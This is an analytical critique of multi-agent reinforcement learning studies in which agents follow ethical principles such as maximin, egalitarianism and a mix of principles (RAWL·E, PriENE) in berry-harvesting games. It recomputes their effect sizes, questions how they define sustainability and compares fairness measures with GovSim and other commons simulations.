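Three of PriENE's five measures overlap with the principles: the Gini index, the minimum and social welfare. Egoism has no clear counterpart among the measures, because every egoist tries to do well for itself, whereas the maximum covers only the most successful agent. Episode length is the only measure that no principle directly targets.

This complicates the comparison between a mix and a single principle, because a PriENE society trains on rules related to all three measures, while a maximin society trains on a rule related to only one. The mix therefore has a built-in advantage if societies are compared by how many measures they do well on. PriENE's results are more impressive if it beats a single-principle society on the measure related to that society's principle, or keeps its members alive for longer.

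Still, the agents' rules do not exactly match the experimenters' measures. If everyone's berries double, from 6, 3, 2, 1 to 12, 6, 4, 2, the Gini index stays at 0.33 because it depends only on shares. *EG* doubles from 6 to 12, so an egalitarian agent would receive a penalty for a change that does not affect the Gini index. The variables may also differ. If PriENE uses RAWL·E's definition of well-being, its agents learn from changes in days left to live, but Woodgate and Ajmeri score them on berries.

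### What does "sustainability" mean here?

Woodgate summarises the PriENE result as higher "fairness and sustainability". In the Bristol studies, "sustainability" means that a society gains a lot and survives for a long time, whereas a harvest is ordinarily called sustainable if it leaves enough behind for the stock to recover. Gains and survival are worth measuring, but they do not show how the agents treat their food supply.

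In RAWL·E's games, a new berry replaces each one eaten. The agents can empty the grid by hoarding all 12 berries, but it starts to refill when one of them eats. Berries can be permanently lost only if an agent dies with them in its bag and the program does not return them to the grid, because then nobody can eat them and nothing will replace them.

Berries probably regrow in Colours harvest, since the societies accumulated between 66 and 80 berries per episode on average and RAWL·E's grids start with only 12. However, Colours harvest could start with more, and the PriENE paper does not mention whether berries regrow, so this needs to be checked in the published code.

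Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments*, deliberately removed depletion from their Ethical Gathering Game. Two agents of unequal ability collect apples from three cells and can give or take apples through a donation box. At every step, each empty cell has a 5 per cent chance of refilling if no agent is standing on it, so an unoccupied cell takes 20 steps to refill on average. By their account, apples in the original Gathering game stop growing once every cell is empty, and they dropped this rule to focus on whether both agents survive. Without the rule, leaving apples unpicked does not help more grow, and because a full cell cannot produce another apple, the group gathers most by picking each one as soon as it appears.

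| Game | How food returns | Can over-harvesting destroy the stock? |
|---|---|---|
| RAWL·E's berry games | One berry grows for each berry eaten | No |
| Colours harvest (PriENE) | Not specified in the paper | Probably not |
| Ethical Gathering Game | Each empty cell refills at random | No |
| Commons game (Harvest) | Faster when more apples remain nearby | Yes, until the episode ends |
| GovSim | The remaining stock doubles each month, up to a limit | Yes, for good |

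### Measures for a stock that can run out

Perolat and colleagues' commons game needs a measure that shows whether the apples last. They use the average time at which agents collect them:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} t^i\right]$$

where *t*ⁱ is the average step at which agent *i* receives a reward. If a society picks ten apples at steps 10, 20 and so on up to 100, *S* is 55. If it picks them at steps 100, 200 and so on up to 1,000, *S* is 550. The total is the same, but in the first case the agents have nothing for the last 900 steps. When over-picking was at its worst in Perolat and colleagues' experiment, the trees were bare by about step 500, less than halfway through the episode.

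*S* can mislead on its own. A society that picks a single apple at step 990 scores 990. Stripping every tree just before the end also raises *S*, though it would be disastrous if the game continued. Perolat and colleagues therefore report *S* alongside efficiency, equality and peace, which they define as the average number of agents not in a time-out. With 12 agents and 1,000 steps, 40 hits that each remove an agent for 25 steps would lower peace from 12 to 11. In their experiment, sustainability recovered while peace declined, which a single overall score could have hidden.

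Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, measure the danger to the stock more directly. Their simulation, GovSim, has language models share a resource such as a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents fish, and whatever is left doubles, up to the limit of 100. If the stock falls below 5 tons it collapses, and nobody can catch anything again. The sustainability threshold is the most that the group can take this month without leaving a smaller stock next month:

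$$f(t) = \max\{x \mid g(h(t)-x) \ge h(t)\}$$

Here *h*(*t*) is the stock and *g* is the growth multiplier, which is 2, so the threshold is half the stock. When the lake is full, the threshold is 50 tons, or 10 tons for each of five agents.

Catching slightly too much each month can empty the lake. If each agent takes 12 tons in the first month, 40 tons remain and grow to 80. If they do the same in the second month, 20 remain and grow to 40. In the third month they want 60 tons but find only 40, and they take it all. Their total catch is 160 tons, while agents who took 10 tons each per month would have caught 600 over 12 months.

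Piatti and colleagues measure survival time, which is the number of months the stock lasts, and survival rate, which is the share of runs that last all 12 months. They also measure efficiency, which is the catch as a percentage of the 600 tons, capped at 100 per cent. The society above scores 27 per cent, and one that empties the lake in the first month scores 17 per cent. Because of the cap, agents who fish sustainably and then take everything in the last month gain no extra efficiency.

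They also measure over-usage, the percentage of individual catches that exceed the threshold. As printed, the formula compares one agent's catch with the threshold for the whole group. The society above would therefore score zero, because 12 tons is far less than 50, even though the lake is empty by the third month. Dividing the threshold by the number of agents matches the idea of over-usage. Every catch in the example is then too large, and over-usage is 100 per cent.

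GovSim's measures also work for a harm that agents have to remove. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) presents a version in which housemates must clear rubbish before their home becomes unlivable, and measures total loss instead of total gain.

Piatti and colleagues also come closer than the Bristol studies to testing robustness in its usual sense. They add a greedy newcomer to an established community and measure how well cooperation holds up. Woodgate and colleagues describe robustness as the ability to withstand adversity, but they measure it by episode length in a game with no outside shock.

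### What averages over episodes hide

In a society whose minimum experience averages 3, the worst-off agent may get three berries in every episode, or six in half the episodes and none in the rest. Woodgate and Ajmeri report only averages for PriENE, so readers cannot tell which pattern their societies followed. Woodgate and colleagues give standard deviations for RAWL·E. In one of their games, where episodes were limited to 50 steps, the comparison society lasted 38 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 14. Many episodes must have ended well before the average, while others ran close to the limit.

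*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) compares four ways of discouraging a single agent in Craftax, a survival game, from unethical acts such as killing harmless creatures. One limits the average number of violations. Another limits violations within each episode, so good conduct in one episode cannot make up for bad conduct in another.

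On the killing task, agents trained by these two methods had nearly the same average score (34.3 and 34.2) and nearly the same rate of violations (1.6 and 1.7 per 1,000 steps). But the agent with the average limit killed more than one creature in 1.3 per cent of episodes, compared with 0.4 per cent for the agent with the per-episode limit. An agent trained on a simple weighted sum did so in 13.8 per cent of episodes, but its average violation rate was also almost twice as high, so part of that difference would show up in the averages.

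A second task defined sustainability differently, as staying within a fixed budget of eight units of wood per episode. The two agents had similar average scores, but the one with the per-episode limit went more than one unit over budget in 10 per cent of episodes, compared with 55 per cent for the one with the average limit. Singh and colleagues regard this as the weaker test, and they trained only three copies of each agent. But their measure of the worst tenth of episodes would be easy to add to the berry games, where an average can hide the episodes in which an agent starves.

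The result also depends on whether the Gini index is calculated before or after averaging over episodes. Suppose two agents end one episode with 10 and 0 berries and the next with 0 and 10. The index is 0.5 in each episode, so its average is 0.5. If each agent's berries are averaged first, both agents have 5 and the index is 0. The value of 0.5 reflects the inequality within each episode, and the value of 0 reflects that neither agent was worse off overall.

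The Gini index is the same whichever agents are poor, which matters in games where some agents start with a disadvantage, such as a scarce colour of berry. *Using Protected Attributes to Consider Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems* (La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes measures that compare groups instead. They start from a protected attribute, a characteristic that should not reduce an agent's expected reward. Demographic parity requires agents with and without the attribute to have the same expected reward if they are otherwise alike. Counterfactual fairness requires an agent's expected reward to stay the same if only the attribute changes. Conditional statistical parity compares only agents who share some legitimate reason for earning more or less.

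La Malfa and colleagues define these measures but don't test them in a simulation. Their score for demographic parity is flawed because it adds up the differences between agents with the attribute and agents without it, and positive and negative differences can cancel. If two short agents expect 6 and 1 berries and two otherwise identical tall agents expect 4 and 3, the differences are 2, 3, −3 and −2. They add up to zero, the same score as perfect parity. Adding the absolute values of the differences would avoid this.

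## What happens when every agent follows maximin?

In two games, Woodgate and colleagues compared societies of RAWL·E agents, which all follow maximin, with societies of ordinary learners. The maximin societies were more equal, and their worst-off members had more days left to live, but the societies lasted hardly any longer. It is less clear how much of the difference is due to maximin, because the two kinds of agent also received different rewards for picking and eating berries.

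### The two games

The capabilities harvest game has tall and short agents, and the allotment harvest game has separate plots. In both games, an agent that finds too little food depends on what the others throw to it.

Woodgate and colleagues tested each society of four agents over 2,000 episodes of at most 50 steps. The agents took no random actions, and their networks had two hidden layers of 128 units.

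The baseline society consists of DQN agents without an ethics module. They learn only from their own reward, which includes 0.5 for every berry they throw. The study therefore compares maximin agents with selfish agents that are rewarded for sharing. This is a harder test for RAWL·E than a comparison with selfish agents that gain nothing by throwing berries.

### How the program finds norms

Whenever an agent acts, its norms module looks for a matching habit among the if-then rules it has recorded and updates that habit's fitness, or adds a new habit if it finds none. The fitness of a habit is

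$$\tau = \text{num} \times r' \times \lambda^{\eta}$$

where num is how often the agent has used the habit, *r′* the reward it brought (including any sanction), η its age and λ a decay rate. If λ were 0.9, a habit five steps old that the agent had used ten times for a reward of 0.9 would have a fitness of 10 × 0.9 × 0.59, or 5.3. Every ten steps, the module deletes the least fit habits if the list has grown too long.

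A habit counts as a norm once 90 per cent of the agents share it. These societies have four agents, so all four must share it, since three would be only 75 per cent. If the program counts only living agents, though, any habit of a sole survivor would count as a norm.

The module only records norms, and nothing in the pseudocode passes them back to the network that selects acts. No agent punishes another for breaking a norm either. Woodgate and colleagues word their hypotheses as claims that the norms lead to better outcomes, but both the norms and the outcomes result from what the networks have learned. One way to test the norms themselves would be to disable throwing in a trained society and measure how far the minimum falls.

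### More equal, but barely longer-lived

For each measure, Woodgate and colleagues used a Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks the values from both societies together and checks whether one society's values tend to rank higher. They called a difference significant if *p* was below 0.01. They also computed Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two means divided by the pooled standard deviation. On their scale, a *d* below 0.2 is negligible, 0.2 to 0.5 small, 0.5 to 0.8 medium, and anything higher large.

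| Measure | Allotment: baseline | Allotment: RAWL·E | *d* | Capabilities: baseline | Capabilities: RAWL·E | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index, well-being | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.58 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 1.58 |
| Gini index, berries eaten | 0.14 | 0.06 | 1.32 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Minimum well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 | 3.09 | 5.81 | 7.69 | 3.71 |
| Minimum berries eaten | 3.79 | 4.50 | 0.27 | 3.62 | 3.98 | 0.15 |
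| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 | 0.64 | 35.25 | 37.05 | 0.45 |
| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 | 0.14 | 16.52 | 16.96 | 0.04 |
| Episode length | 47.36 | 48.19 | 0.11 | 38.07 | 40.50 | 0.18 |

In the allotment game, inequality of well-being halved and the worst-off agent's well-being rose by half. Total well-being rose by 16 per cent, so the worst-off did not gain at the expense of the group as a whole. The paper's text gives the baseline total as 20.60, but that is the number of berries that RAWL·E agents ate. The table's figure of 51.50 must be right, because only that figure fits the reported effect size.

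The minimum and total number of berries eaten did not differ significantly in either game. Episode length did, but by less than one step in the allotment game and about two and a half in the other. Both effects are negligible on the researchers' own scale. The allotment societies had little room to improve, since the baseline already averaged 47 of a possible 50 steps.

Woodgate and colleagues find the benefits of maximin clearer in the allotment game than in the capabilities game, where they suggest that agents get in each other's way on the smaller grid. This is plausible for well-being, but episode length improved more on the smaller grid.

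### When do the agents throw berries?

Norms of throwing emerged in both kinds of society. In both games, RAWL·E agents learned to throw a berry if their own health is high, they carry a medium number of berries and a neighbour's well-being is low. This is close to what a follower of maximin should do. A broader norm, to throw whenever health is high, also emerged in the capabilities game. Woodgate and colleagues count it as an advantage that this norm covers more situations, but it does not depend on whether anyone needs the berry.

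| Throwing norms | Baseline | RAWL·E | *d* as printed | *d* from the printed means and deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities: number of uses | 14.61 | 26.58 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Capabilities: fitness | 25.61 | 57.62 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Allotment: number of uses | 26.32 | 41.94 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Allotment: fitness | 46.50 | 64.34 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

RAWL·E agents used their throwing norms 82 per cent more often than the baseline in the capabilities game and 59 per cent more often in the allotment game. The paper reports both differences as small, but its formula gives medium effects when applied to the printed means and standard deviations, so the reported effect sizes understate the change in behaviour.

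The fitness figures are harder to interpret. Fitness includes the sanction, so a throw that helps the poorest scores higher in a RAWL·E society than in a baseline society, even if agents throw equally often in both. The averages also don't fit the formula. A baseline agent earns 0.5 for a throw, so the fitness of a throwing norm should be at most about half the number of times it is used, but in the table fitness is nearly twice the number of uses. The program probably calculates fitness in some other way, perhaps by adding up rewards.

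Even the number of uses is an imperfect measure of help. Because every throw earns 0.5, two agents could pass the same berry back and forth and collect the reward each time. Counting the berries that agents received from others and then ate would measure help better.

### 2,000 episodes or 50 steps?

Woodgate and colleagues found the difference in minimum berries eaten in the allotment game not significant, which is puzzling because its *d* is 0.27. As a rule of thumb, with *n* values in each group, a difference is significant at the 0.01 level if *d* exceeds about 2.58 × √(2/*n*), which is 0.08 for 2,000 episodes per society. They also say they chose their test because their sample was small, but 2,000 episodes is not a small sample.

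The captions of their graphs suggest that, for minimum and total scores, they averaged all the episodes at each time step, which leaves 50 values per society. The threshold is then 0.52, which is consistent with what they report. The 0.64 for total well-being in the allotment game is significant, while the 0.45 in the capabilities game, for which they claim no significance, falls short, as do all four results for minimum and total berries eaten.

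If this is what they did, the very large effects on minimum well-being, 3.09 and 3.71, are inflated. Averaging over 2,000 episodes removes the random variation between episodes, so the standard deviation reflects only how the average changes between step 1 and step 50. The worst-off agent was better off on average, but these figures do not show how reliably that held across episodes. The test also assumes that successive steps are independent, which they are not.

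Second, the results for berries eaten are weaker evidence of "no difference" than they seem. The number of berries eaten starts at zero and grows throughout an episode. This growth accounts for most of the standard deviation, so a moderate difference between the societies would be hard to detect. A better analysis would use one final score from each episode.

It would also compare several independently trained societies of each kind, because 2,000 test episodes cannot show whether training another society would produce equally generous agents. Woodgate and colleagues say their results were consistent when they varied the number of agents, the supply of berries and other settings. This is somewhat reassuring, but they print figures only for the final settings.

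### Is it maximin or the pay?

To keep RAWL·E agents from earning more reward overall, Woodgate and colleagues lowered some of their ordinary rewards:

| Event | Baseline | RAWL·E |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a berry | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Eat a berry | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Throw a berry | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fail to eat or throw | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Survive the episode | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Die | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Raise or lower the minimum | 0 | +0.4 or −0.4 |

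They call this a fairer comparison, but they score societies on berries, well-being and survival, not on reward, so a larger reward would not have raised RAWL·E's scores automatically. The change also makes sharing relatively more attractive. A baseline agent with a berry in its bag gives up 0.5 in immediate reward if it throws the berry instead of eating it, while a RAWL·E agent gives up only 0.3, before any sanction. The RAWL·E agent also loses less when it tries to throw and fails, which makes throwing easier to learn.

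If the throw raises the minimum, the sanction brings its reward to 0.9, which is 0.1 more than the reward for eating. In the baseline, throwing earned 0.5 less than eating, and a third of this 0.6 rise comes from the lower reward for eating. Neither the sanction nor the lower reward for eating would be enough alone to make throwing the better-rewarded action. With the baseline's rewards plus the sanction, eating would still earn 1.0 and throwing 0.9. These are only immediate rewards, and a trained agent also takes later ones into account, but they show that the lower reward for eating favours sharing too.

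A third society, whose agents receive RAWL·E's ordinary rewards but no sanction, would separate the effect of the sanction from that of the altered rewards. Any difference between this society and RAWL·E would be due to the sanction, and any difference between it and the baseline would be due to the altered rewards. A fourth society, with the baseline's rewards and the sanction, would show whether the two changes work only in combination.

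Another control could test whether it matters that the sanction depends on the worst-off. Agents would receive a bonus for any throw, whoever caught the berry, set so that they received as much from it on average as RAWL·E agents receive from sanctions. If they did just as well, the benefit would come from rewarding gifts rather than from maximin. There is some reason to doubt that maximin produces the benefit, because in the PriENE study, which used a different game, Woodgate and Ajmeri's maximin society had almost the same inequality and minimum as their egoists.

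### Why does anyone starve?

Under the published settings, no agent could starve within 50 steps, yet many episodes ended early. Woodgate and colleagues also tried a loss of 0.1 per step, but an agent without food would still live until step 50. None of the starting values and rates of loss they list would explain an average of 38 steps.

The well-being figures support the same conclusion. The printed formula gives each agent 500 days left to live at the start. In the results, the four baseline agents in the allotment game have about 52 days in total, and the worst-off has seven. The agents in the runs seem to have lived close to starvation, so they probably started with much less health than the paper states, lost it faster, or both. The program could also end episodes for some other reason.

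The answer affects how important the main result is. With the printed settings, a berry is worth ten days, so the worst-off agent's gain of 3.64 days is about a third of a berry. With a loss of 0.1 per step, a berry is worth one day, and the same gain is between three and four berries. The settings also determine whether it matters that an agent needs 0.6 points of health to throw. With 5.0 points at the start, no agent could fall below that level in 50 steps, but if health is scarce, the rule would stop weak agents from giving food away. Anyone who repeats the experiment should first check the starting health and the rate of loss in the public code.

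### Did Rawls mean maximin for single acts?

Rawls proposed his principle for the major institutions that distribute rights, duties and advantages, which he called the basic structure of society. *Towards Just AI Systems*, an online forum essay, objects to applying it to individual algorithmic decisions. According to the essay, Rawls warned that distributing goods case by case would paralyse social cooperation. The objection seems to apply to RAWL·E, whose agents check the minimum after every step.

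The essay gives an example in which a committee awards scholarships to two students, Dana and Eli, in two rounds. In the first, the committee can award 2 to Dana and 5 to Eli, or 2 to each. In the second, it can award 6 to Dana and 2 to Eli, or 2 to each. On the essay's reading, Rawls's principle rules out an inequality that does not benefit the worse-off student, so the committee chooses equal awards both times and each student receives a total of 4. With the unequal awards, Dana would have received 8 and Eli 7.

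This example doesn't quite work against maximin as RAWL·E uses it. The lowest award is 2 under every option, so a rule based only on the minimum ranks them equally. The example works if the unequal awards are instead 1 and 5 in the first round and 5 and 1 in the second. Maximin then ranks the equal awards higher each time, and the students end up with 4 each when they could have had 6 each.

RAWL·E avoids part of this problem because its agents compare everyone's current well-being, which includes the effects of earlier acts. If Dana and Eli start with nothing, the unequal awards raise the lower total from 0 to 1 and then from 1 to 6. Each step would earn a positive sanction, as would the equal awards. A RAWL·E agent therefore has no reason to reject the better course, but because the sanction ignores the size of the gain, it doesn't lead the agent to prefer that course.

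The essay also argues that luck evens out over many decisions. It compares a lottery that pays 1, 2 or 5 with one that pays 1, 2 or 3. In both, the middle prize has a 60 per cent chance and the others 20 per cent each. The worst prize is the same, and the essay takes Rawls's principle to favour the second lottery because its prizes are more even. Yet after ten draws, someone with moderately bad luck (one standard deviation below the average) has about 19.7 from the first lottery and 18 from the second. This argument requires the draws to be independent, but in the allotment game an agent with a poor plot keeps it for the whole episode.

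The best reply to the objection is that some algorithms are part of the basic structure. The essay considers a national system that sets everyone's taxes, benefits and insurance premiums. It argues that such a system would still interact with housing, labour markets and other algorithms, and that Rawls wanted their joint effect judged as one scheme. That is a good answer for real systems, including a single robot that followed maximin in a city full of other institutions, but a weak one for the berry games. Those games have no other institutions, so a designer who gives all four agents the same rule decides how the whole society shares its food.

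But this reply supports the way Woodgate and colleagues score their societies more than the way they train their agents. If Rawls's principle applies to the society as a whole, the designer should choose the arrangement that gives the worst-off the best prospects over an episode, which doesn't have to involve checking the minimum after every act. In the allotment game, letting everyone pick berries on every plot might help the poorest more than gifts do. Rawls's theory also includes fair equality of opportunity and gives equal basic liberties priority over maximin, while RAWL·E adopts maximin alone and takes the unequal plots as given. Woodgate warns that looking only at algorithms can undermine fairness, and she proposes involving the people these systems affect.

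## Does a mix of principles do better than one?

Woodgate and Ajmeri found that their PriENE society, whose agents average several principles, was about as equal as their egalitarian society and ate about as much as their maximin society. No society with a single principle did both. However, PriENE did not come first on every measure, and the experiment cannot show whether mixing the principles caused these results.

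### Five societies in one game

Woodgate and Ajmeri compared PriENE with egoist, utilitarian, maximin and egalitarian societies in Colours harvest, where each agent can collect only one colour of berry. The comparison ran for 1,000 episodes of up to 200 steps each. Their three-page conference paper reports only average scores. A longer version, in the *Proceedings of the Third International Workshop on Citizen-Centric Multiagent Systems 2025*, adds the settings, rewards and standard deviations.

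Each episode starts with four agents and 12 berries on an 8-by-8 grid. An agent's score is the number of berries it eats by the end. Every society ate far more than 12 berries per episode on average, so berries must regrow during the game.

The rewards match those in RAWL·E. Agents get 0.5 for throwing a berry, and for picking or eating one, those with an ethical principle get 0.8 and egoists get 1.0. The four ethical societies therefore differ only in their sanctions, so comparing PriENE with maximin, for example, is cleaner than comparing either with the egoists, whose rewards also differ.

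### How the averaging works

After each act, a PriENE agent computes one sanction for utilitarianism, one for maximin and one for egalitarianism. Each is +0.4, 0 or −0.4, and the agent takes the mean:

$$F = \frac{f_{UT}+f_{MA}+f_{EG}}{3}$$

The agent adds *F* to its ordinary reward, which stands for egoism.

The four agents from the earlier example hold 6, 3, 2 and 1 berries. Leaving hunger aside, four possible acts bring these sanctions:

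| Act | Utilitarian | Maximin | Egalitarian | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The poorest picks a berry | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.40 |
| The richest throws a berry to the poorest | 0 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.27 |
| The second-richest throws a berry to the poorest | 0 | +0.4 | 0 | +0.13 |
| The richest picks another berry | +0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |

When the richest agent picks another berry, the total rises, the minimum stays the same and inequality grows, so the three sanctions cancel to zero. An act that affected nobody would also bring zero, so the agent cannot use *F* to distinguish an act on which the principles conflict from one that none of them rewards or penalises.

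Averaging also makes most sanctions smaller, because an agent gets the full 0.4 only if all three principles agree. This changes what the richest agent gains by sharing. The next table adds the ordinary reward to the sanction for two of its options:

| Society | Throw a berry to the poorest | Pick another berry | Advantage of throwing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 0.90 | 0.40 | +0.50 |
| Maximin | 0.90 | 0.80 | +0.10 |
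| PriENE | 0.77 | 0.80 | −0.03 |
| Egoist | 0.50 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| Utilitarian | 0.50 | 1.20 | −0.70 |

If only immediate rewards mattered, the egalitarian society should end up the most equal, followed by the maximin, PriENE, egoist and utilitarian societies. The four single-principle societies finished in that order on the Gini index, but PriENE finished first instead of third, which immediate rewards alone do not explain.

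### The results

Woodgate and Ajmeri call their results preliminary. The table gives the average for each measure, with the best average in bold. The standard deviations in brackets come from the workshop version.

| Society | Gini index | Minimum | Maximum | Total | Episode length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoist | 0.43 (0.14) | 2.06 (2.43) | 35.48 (11.66) | 69.12 (34.08) | 95.08 (83.91) |
| Utilitarian | 0.48 (0.11) | 1.96 (2.15) | **42.90** (5.72) | 77.14 (21.90) | 100.55 (83.75) |
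| Maximin | 0.42 (0.12) | 2.09 (2.14) | 37.95 (9.50) | **79.51** (29.06) | 106.20 (85.38) |
| Egalitarian | 0.38 (0.14) | **3.23** (4.69) | 29.28 (12.05) | 65.82 (39.13) | 94.83 (79.48) |
| PriENE | **0.37** (0.11) | 2.81 (2.59) | 35.00 (11.47) | 78.64 (34.19) | **106.85** (82.12) |

PriENE and the egalitarian society have nearly the same level of inequality, and the utilitarian society is clearly the least equal. None of the five societies is close to equal. The highest possible Gini index for four agents is 0.75, so PriENE's 0.37 is about half the maximum. In every society, the worst-fed agent ate less than 5 per cent of the berries, while an equal share would have been 25 per cent.

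The egalitarian society has the highest average minimum, at 3.23 berries, but the standard deviation is larger than that average. A few very good episodes could produce such figures. For example, if the worst-fed agent ate one berry in 80 per cent of episodes and 12 in the rest, the average would be 3.2 and the standard deviation 4.4. PriENE's minimum is lower on average but varies less, so its worst-fed agent may do better in a typical episode. The medians would show whether it does, but Woodgate and Ajmeri do not report them.

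The utilitarian society has the highest maximum and PriENE the second-lowest, though a high maximum is not clearly desirable. The total numbers of berries eaten in the maximin, PriENE and utilitarian societies are within 2.4 of one another, and the egoist and egalitarian societies eat considerably fewer.

PriENE's episodes lasted longest on average, at 106.85 steps, followed by maximin's at 106.20. Few episodes lasted close to the average, however. The reported standard deviations are between 79 and 85, whereas lengths spread evenly from 0 to 200 would give 58, so many episodes must have been very short and many others must have run close to the 200-step limit. For example, if 43 per cent of episodes lasted 200 steps and the rest ended at step 30, the average would be 103 and the standard deviation 84. In that case, PriENE's 12-step lead over the egoists would mean that about seven more episodes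 in every hundred reached the limit.

The standard deviations also conflict with the reported health settings. Agents start with 5.0 points of health, and the workshop version gives the loss per step as 0.1 in its text but 0.01 in its table. At 0.01, no agent could starve within 200 steps, so every episode would run to the limit. At 0.1, no agent could die before step 50, but the reported averages and standard deviations are possible only if some episodes in every society ended by step 34. Either the runs used other values, or the standard deviations describe something other than whole episodes.

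Woodgate and Ajmeri also do not make clear whether the 1,000 episodes included training or came after it. If they included it, many of the short episodes may come from agents that had not yet learned to feed themselves.

### Which differences are large enough to matter?

Woodgate and Ajmeri report no significance tests, but the standard deviations make it possible to calculate Cohen's *d*, the effect size Woodgate and colleagues used for RAWL·E. In this table, a positive number means PriENE did better than the society at the top of the column.

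| Measure | Egoist | Utilitarian | Maximin | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.30 | −0.11 |
| Maximum | −0.04 | −0.87 | −0.28 | 0.49 |
| Total | 0.28 | 0.05 | −0.03 | 0.35 |
| Episode length | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.15 |

With 1,000 independent episodes per society, a difference is significant at the 0.01 level if the absolute value of *d* is above about 0.12. By that standard, PriENE does better in 11 of the 20 comparisons and worse in two, both on the maximum. The other seven differences are not significant.

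PriENE ranks first on two measures, but it is effectively level with the egalitarian society on the Gini index and with the maximin society on episode length. However, it is clearly fairer than the maximin society, with no clear disadvantage in food or survival. Its agents also eat more and last longer than those in the egalitarian society, and it is not clearly less fair. Together, these comparisons are the best argument for the mix, stronger than the one Woodgate and Ajmeri make from the averages.

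### Does the mix beat each principle on its own measure?

Woodgate and Ajmeri highlight that PriENE has a lower Gini index than the egalitarian society, a higher minimum than the maximin society and a higher total than the utilitarian society. All three results are true of the averages, but only the result for the minimum is well supported.

The comparison with the egalitarian society rests on inequality scores of 0.37 and 0.38. Because both are rounded, the real difference could be anything from almost zero to almost 0.02. The result also depends on measuring inequality by shares. The egalitarian agents learned from *EG*, which adds up absolute distances from the average, and in absolute terms their society is more equal than the PriENE society. The best-fed agent in the egalitarian society ate on average 26 more berries than the worst-fed, while the gap in the PriENE society was 32.

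The utilitarian comparison, 78.64 against 77.14, has an effect size of 0.05, and the difference could easily be due to chance. PriENE's societies also lasted longer, which gave them more time to eat. Dividing the average total by the average length gives about 0.77 berries per step for the utilitarian society and 0.74 for PriENE.

| Society | Gap between best- and worst-fed | Average of the middle two agents | Berries eaten per step |
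|---|---|---|---|
| Egoist | 33.4 | 15.8 | 0.73 |
| Utilitarian | 40.9 | 16.1 | 0.77 |
| Maximin | 35.9 | 19.7 | 0.75 |
| Egalitarian | 26.1 | 16.7 | 0.69 |
| PriENE | 32.2 | 20.4 | 0.74 |

PriENE's worst-fed agent ate 2.81 berries, a third more than the 2.09 eaten by the maximin society's, and the difference is too large to put down to variation between episodes. But the maximin society is a weak comparison, because its principle did almost nothing for the worst-fed. Its minimum was only 0.03 berries above the egoist society's. The worst-fed agent in the egalitarian society, which also followed only one principle, ate even more than PriENE's.

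### Is the mixed society the best overall?

In the summary of her doctoral research, Woodgate claims more broadly that PriENE societies have higher fairness and sustainability than societies with single principles. This is wrong if it is meant to cover every measure, because PriENE does not beat any of the other four societies on all five measures. The egoist and utilitarian societies each have a higher maximum than PriENE, the maximin society has a higher maximum and a higher total, and the egalitarian society has a higher minimum. Only the maximin society beats another on every measure. It beats the egoist society, though by tiny margins on the Gini index and the minimum.

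Leaving out the maximum improves PriENE's position. It then beats the egoists and the utilitarians on all four remaining measures, and the other two societies on three of them.

Picking an overall winner requires weighing fairness against plenty. One way is Sen's formula, which multiplies the average by 1 minus the Gini index. It gives PriENE about 12.4, maximin 11.5, egalitarianism 10.2, utilitarianism 10.0 and egoism 9.8. These scores are approximate because they use averages over all episodes, but PriENE leads by a reasonable margin.

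People who hold only one of the principles would not all prefer the same society. A follower of Rawls who cares about the worst-fed agent should prefer the egalitarian society, and a utilitarian who counts berries should prefer the maximin society. An egalitarian could choose PriENE for its more equal shares or the egalitarian society for its smaller gaps. The mix is a good compromise for someone who values several of these things, but that person already accepts the case for combining principles.

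### Why might single principles miss their targets?

The maximin result is the most puzzling, because in RAWL·E's allotment game the same sanction was part of a change that halved the inequality of well-being. Agents' deaths may explain the difference. The sanction depends only on living agents, whereas the minimum score appears to count everyone. Once the worst-fed agent has starved, its score can't rise, and the sanction protects the next-poorest agent instead.

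The averages fit this explanation. The maximin society ate 10.4 more berries per episode than the egoists. Of these, 7.9 went to the two agents in the middle, 2.5 to the best-fed and almost none to the worst-fed. In PriENE, the middle two ate 9.3 more berries than under egoism, the worst-fed ate 0.75 more and the best-fed ate slightly fewer. Most of the mix's gain over egoism therefore went to the middle two agents. A record of when each agent died would show whether this explanation is right.

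A second possibility is that the sanctions and the scores measure different things. The sanctions depend on days left to live, which are calculated partly from the berries in an agent's bag, but the scores count only berries eaten. An agent that throws a berry to a starving neighbour gets its bonus at once, even if the neighbour dies before eating it. In a long game with many deaths, many gifts could go uneaten.

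The utilitarian agents may have fallen short because their sanction does not reward keeping others alive. This fits the way their society eats quickly but does not last as long as the maximin or PriENE societies. Hunger may make the problem worse. If an agent loses 0.1 points of health per step, as the workshop version's text states, each step lowers its well-being by exactly as much as one berry raises it. If the comparison includes that loss, a utilitarian agent gets no bonus even for picking a berry.

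The mix might help because the principles support one another. Poor agents can receive gifts only if others have gathered enough to give, and a society gathers more if its members stay alive. Seoyeong Park and Munindar Singh report a comparable effect in *Meal*, a food bank simulation published in the same workshop volume. Their program recommends food to households, and its reward is a weighted sum of the households' satisfaction and the food bank's benefit. Households were more satisfied when the reward gave some weight to the food bank's benefit than when it included only satisfaction. Park and Singh attribute this to the available food reaching more people or suiting them better.

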